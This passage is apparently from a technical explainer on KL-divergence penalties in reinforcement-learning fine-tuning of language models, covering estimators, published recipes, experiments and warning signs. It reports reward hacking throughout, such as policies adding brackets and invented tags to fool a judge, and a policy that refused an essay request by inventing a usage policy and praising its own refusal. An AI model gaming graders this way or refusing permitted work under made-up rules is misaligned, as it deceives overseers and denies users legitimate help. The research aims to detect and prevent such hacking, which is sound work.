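3. The program blends the proposal with the base policy's probabilities, and searches for the blend whose KL divergence from the base policy equals that amount. If the proposal alone diverges by less, it uses the proposal unchanged.
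4. It draws a token and subtracts the log of that token's probability ratio from the remaining budget.

Under this design, a higher reward doesn't allow the policy to diverge further. But the last step tracks divergence only approximately. If the policy raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.3, the divergence is 1.46 nats, but the program subtracts 5.7 nats from the budget if the policy draws that token and adds about 0.36 if it draws another. A single episode can therefore exceed the budget. Subtracting the divergence itself would keep the total within the budget in every episode.

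The base model also has to run alongside the policy whenever the policy generates text. A hard cap doesn't help if the budget is too large, as the silent teacher agents showed.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

No program can add up the KL divergence over every possible text. It draws texts from the policy and averages an estimate over their tokens. Two estimators are common:

K1 = log( policy / base )

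K3 = base / policy − 1 + log( policy / base )

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, provided the policy can still produce everything the base policy can. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples. For example, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19 for a token that has become twice as likely, while K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31 for a token that has become half as likely.

Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, meaning how it changes with each of the network's parameters. A good estimate of the divergence can give a bad estimate of its gradient, depending on where the program puts the estimator. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes texts with a high estimate less likely. Or it can add the estimator to the loss, the quantity that training lowers, and differentiate the formula directly, but this leaves out how changing the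 parameters also changes which texts the policy produces.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and place | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, it averages zero | Often unstable |
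| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

K1 in the loss imposes no penalty on average and only adds noise. The problem with K3 in the loss is harder to notice because training looks normal. Its gradient at each token is that of the reversed divergence, KL(base || policy), which, as explained earlier, barely penalises new behaviour.

Suppose a token has a base probability of one in a million and earns 3 more points of reward than every alternative, with beta at 1. Under the correct penalty, its probability settles at about 0.002 per cent. With K3 in the loss, the reward pushes the token's logit up at a rate of 3p(1 − p), where p is its current probability, and the penalty pushes it down at a rate of p minus the base probability. These rates balance when p is about 67 per cent. An exploit that depends on one rare token can therefore become the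 most likely choice once its extra reward is well above beta, almost regardless of how rare the token was.

Implementations of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) usually put K3 in the loss. GRPO is a popular algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, calls putting K3 in the loss a mistake that nearly every GRPO implementation makes, and recommends putting the penalty in the reward instead.

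In Shah and colleagues' experiments, K1 in the reward also gave better results than K3 in the loss. At a beta of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores were 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on science subjects outside its training. For the Llama model, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. These experiments rewarded answers that matched a known solution, so they measured ability, not protection against reward hacking.

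*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that half the squared log ratio, known as K2, has the correct gradient when placed in the loss, as long as the texts come from the current policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that K2 was stable in language models that generate text by gradual refinement, while K3 caused spikes in the gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise in the divergence estimate by calculating it over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of only the token drawn.

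### What published recipes do now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a predictive base policy, but this is no longer true in general. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, notes that the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the KL penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it. All three are open-weight models from 2025, so it remains unclear whether developers of the leading closed models use the penalty.

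Developers mostly drop the penalty when rewards come from automatic checks. They want the policy to move further from the base policy than a penalty would allow, and the penalty slows training without reliably improving the result. Those who keep it often do so for stability. Shah and colleagues found that using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized some runs that were unstable without a penalty in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from texts that an older version of itself produced.

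Some researchers also leave the penalty out when a language model judges the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default because adding it hadn't improved performance. The case for dropping it is weaker in this setting, because a language-model judge is easier to exploit than a comparison with a known answer.

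### Experiments that vary the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward compared the model's answer with the correct one. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both also included points for formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5 models of two sizes solved. Gradient regularisation, in the last row and explained below, is the team's alternative to the KL penalty.

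| Training | Answer check, 0.5B | Answer check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the answer check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference, which fits the reasons developers give for dropping it. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started when trained without the penalty, and the penalty prevented this collapse. Models trained without it had learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge.

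Liu and colleagues found no such protection. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the true judge and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on the smaller judge's scores with a beta of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every beta. Even the strongest penalty may have been too weak, since at a beta of 0.1 one unit of reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence.

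In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in simulated rule systems, such as a system that deducts points for removed posts and suspended accounts. A KL penalty changed their behaviour only slightly. Training kept moving the models toward a loophole as long as one still earned reward.

A penalty can preserve hacks that training would otherwise have removed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with an imperfect checker, and in one setting the share of hacks fell when there was no penalty. When beta was raised to 0.3, the share no longer fell, and accuracy dropped from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. Holding the policy to the base policy's mix of correct answers and hacks helps only if training would otherwise have made that mix worse.

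*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. In a summarisation task, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the base policy, but the selective method reached a higher peak true reward than any of the penalties. The paper makes much the same argument against the KL penalty as Moya and colleagues, that it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

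### Moving the base policy during training

Some training runs periodically replace the base policy with the current policy and measure the penalty from there. Movement from the original base policy then adds up across rounds, as it does with a trust region. If each round reaches its best policy, k rounds with a penalty strength of beta produce the same policy as a single run at beta/k. For example, five rounds at a beta of 0.3 allow as much movement as one run at 0.06.

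Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence on the Reddit summarisation task, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. They compared a run at a beta of 0.06 with one at 0.3 that reset the base policy every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the equivalence predicts, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. The equivalence doesn't explain this, because two runs with the same final policy would have the same true reward.

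Resets also did better than an ordinary KL penalty for three of the four models tested. The share of summaries that the stronger reward model rated above a reference summary rose by 8 to 16 percentage points for those three and fell by half a point for the fourth. Lowering beta in steps, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as with resets, recovered only part of the gain. On a set of general instructions, resets had no consistent advantage over a KL penalty.

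Resets also let the policy move much further than a single budget of the same total size would. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a million, and each round has a hard budget of one nat. The first round can raise the exploit's probability to 9.5 per cent. The second round starts from that new policy and can raise it to 68 per cent, and the third can make it certain. Without resets, making the exploit certain would require a budget of 13.8 nats. A designer who uses resets should therefore keep a copy of the original base policy and measure the total divergence from it.

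### Penalising steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit of resets by how steeply the reward changes. During each round, the gradient of the expected proxy reward grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model's scores for the policy's outputs became more accurate. They argue that many exploits are narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as an extra bracket, changes its score a lot. The true reward rarely changes so abruptly, so training that avoids steep places should avoid many errors.

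*Gradient regularisation* does this directly by maximising

mean proxy reward − gamma × (length of the gradient)²

where gamma sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again from the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which way the gradient's length increases. On the team's hardware, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost when generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

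The method gave the highest accuracy in all four columns of the GSM8K table. On the general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano picked the 3-billion-parameter model's answers over reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time when the model was trained with the method, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with no penalty.

These comparisons may understate what a KL penalty can do. The team tuned the penalty's strength for the general instructions but not for GSM8K, and they put the penalty in the loss, where the usual estimator has the wrong gradient. The theory assumes continuous actions, unlike words, and a true reward that changes smoothly. If the proxy consistently overrates a whole region of similar answers, gradient regularisation could steer the policy into it. The method doesn't limit distance from the base policy, so the rare-event bound no longer applies.

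### Penalising only suspicious outputs

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty for image generators but applies it only where the proxy looks unreliable. One example is a generator rewarded for legible text in its pictures, such as a name on a shopfront. Ordinary training produced readable words in noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds.

The method gives each image an uncertainty score. It takes the share of the batch that the image outscores on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under two other reward models, which are not part of the reward. If an image outscores 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 40 and 50 per cent on the other two, its uncertainty score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. The method applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10 per cent of the batch. He and colleagues report that this was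 enough to prevent reward hacking.

GARDO also updates the base policy periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others. In a toy problem with several clusters of high reward, the full method found every cluster, while a strong KL penalty kept the reward from rising and a weak one let the policy collapse onto only a few clusters.

The selection works only if the other reward models don't share the proxy's flaw. An exploit that inflates all three models' scores gets a low uncertainty score and no penalty. GARDO also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy stays within a fixed distance of the original generator, because most images get no penalty and the base policy moves.

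### Signs that the limit is failing

The most direct sign that the limit has failed is a proxy reward that keeps rising while performance on an evaluation not used in training stalls or falls. Moya and colleagues proved that hacks can't be detected from the training record alone, so this evaluation needs its own information about correctness. A person can regularly check a random sample of accepted answers. If 5 per cent of accepted answers are hacks, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

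A second language model may not be independent enough to catch what the first one misses. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reason before scoring, the policies earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. But the 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it declined because the rules supposedly prohibited essays. Anyone who read a few of its answers would have noticed the problem, yet it scored 89.6 per cent on a public test of creative writing graded by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

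Other signs come from the training record. They can't prove that a policy is hacking, but they show which outputs to read first.

**Divergence can be concentrated in a few early tokens.** A total of ten nats over a 500-token answer averages 0.02 nats per token, whether it is spread across every token or comes almost entirely from three. If it comes from a few early tokens, the policy may be switching to a new behaviour and then continuing it with little further divergence, as the teacher agents did. A designer can detect this concentration by plotting the average divergence at each position in the answer, but a harmless habit, such as starting every answer with a heading, produces the same pattern.

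A few outputs can have very large probability ratios even when the average log ratio is small. In the earlier power-law example, one output in 1,000 came from a group that had become 100,000 times as likely, but this added only about 0.01 nats to the average. The designer should therefore record the largest ratios as well as the mean, for both single tokens and whole answers, and read the answers with the largest ratios.

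**Loss of variety.** The designer can draw 20 answers to the same prompt from each policy and compare how much they differ. Some loss is normal when a question has one right answer, so the fairest comparison is with the variety among the base policy's correct answers. Comparing the averages of the two KL estimators can also reveal lost variety, and it takes less compute. If the new policy has dropped next tokens that held half of the base policy's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, K1 averages 0.69 but K3 averages only 0.19. The gap of 0.5 is the share of the base policy's probability on tokens that the new policy no longer samples.

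In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a language-model judge, the gradient norm rose just as the true accuracy began to collapse. Training programs usually record this norm already. It may stay low if the policy has found a broad region of answers that the proxy overrates, so a low norm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.
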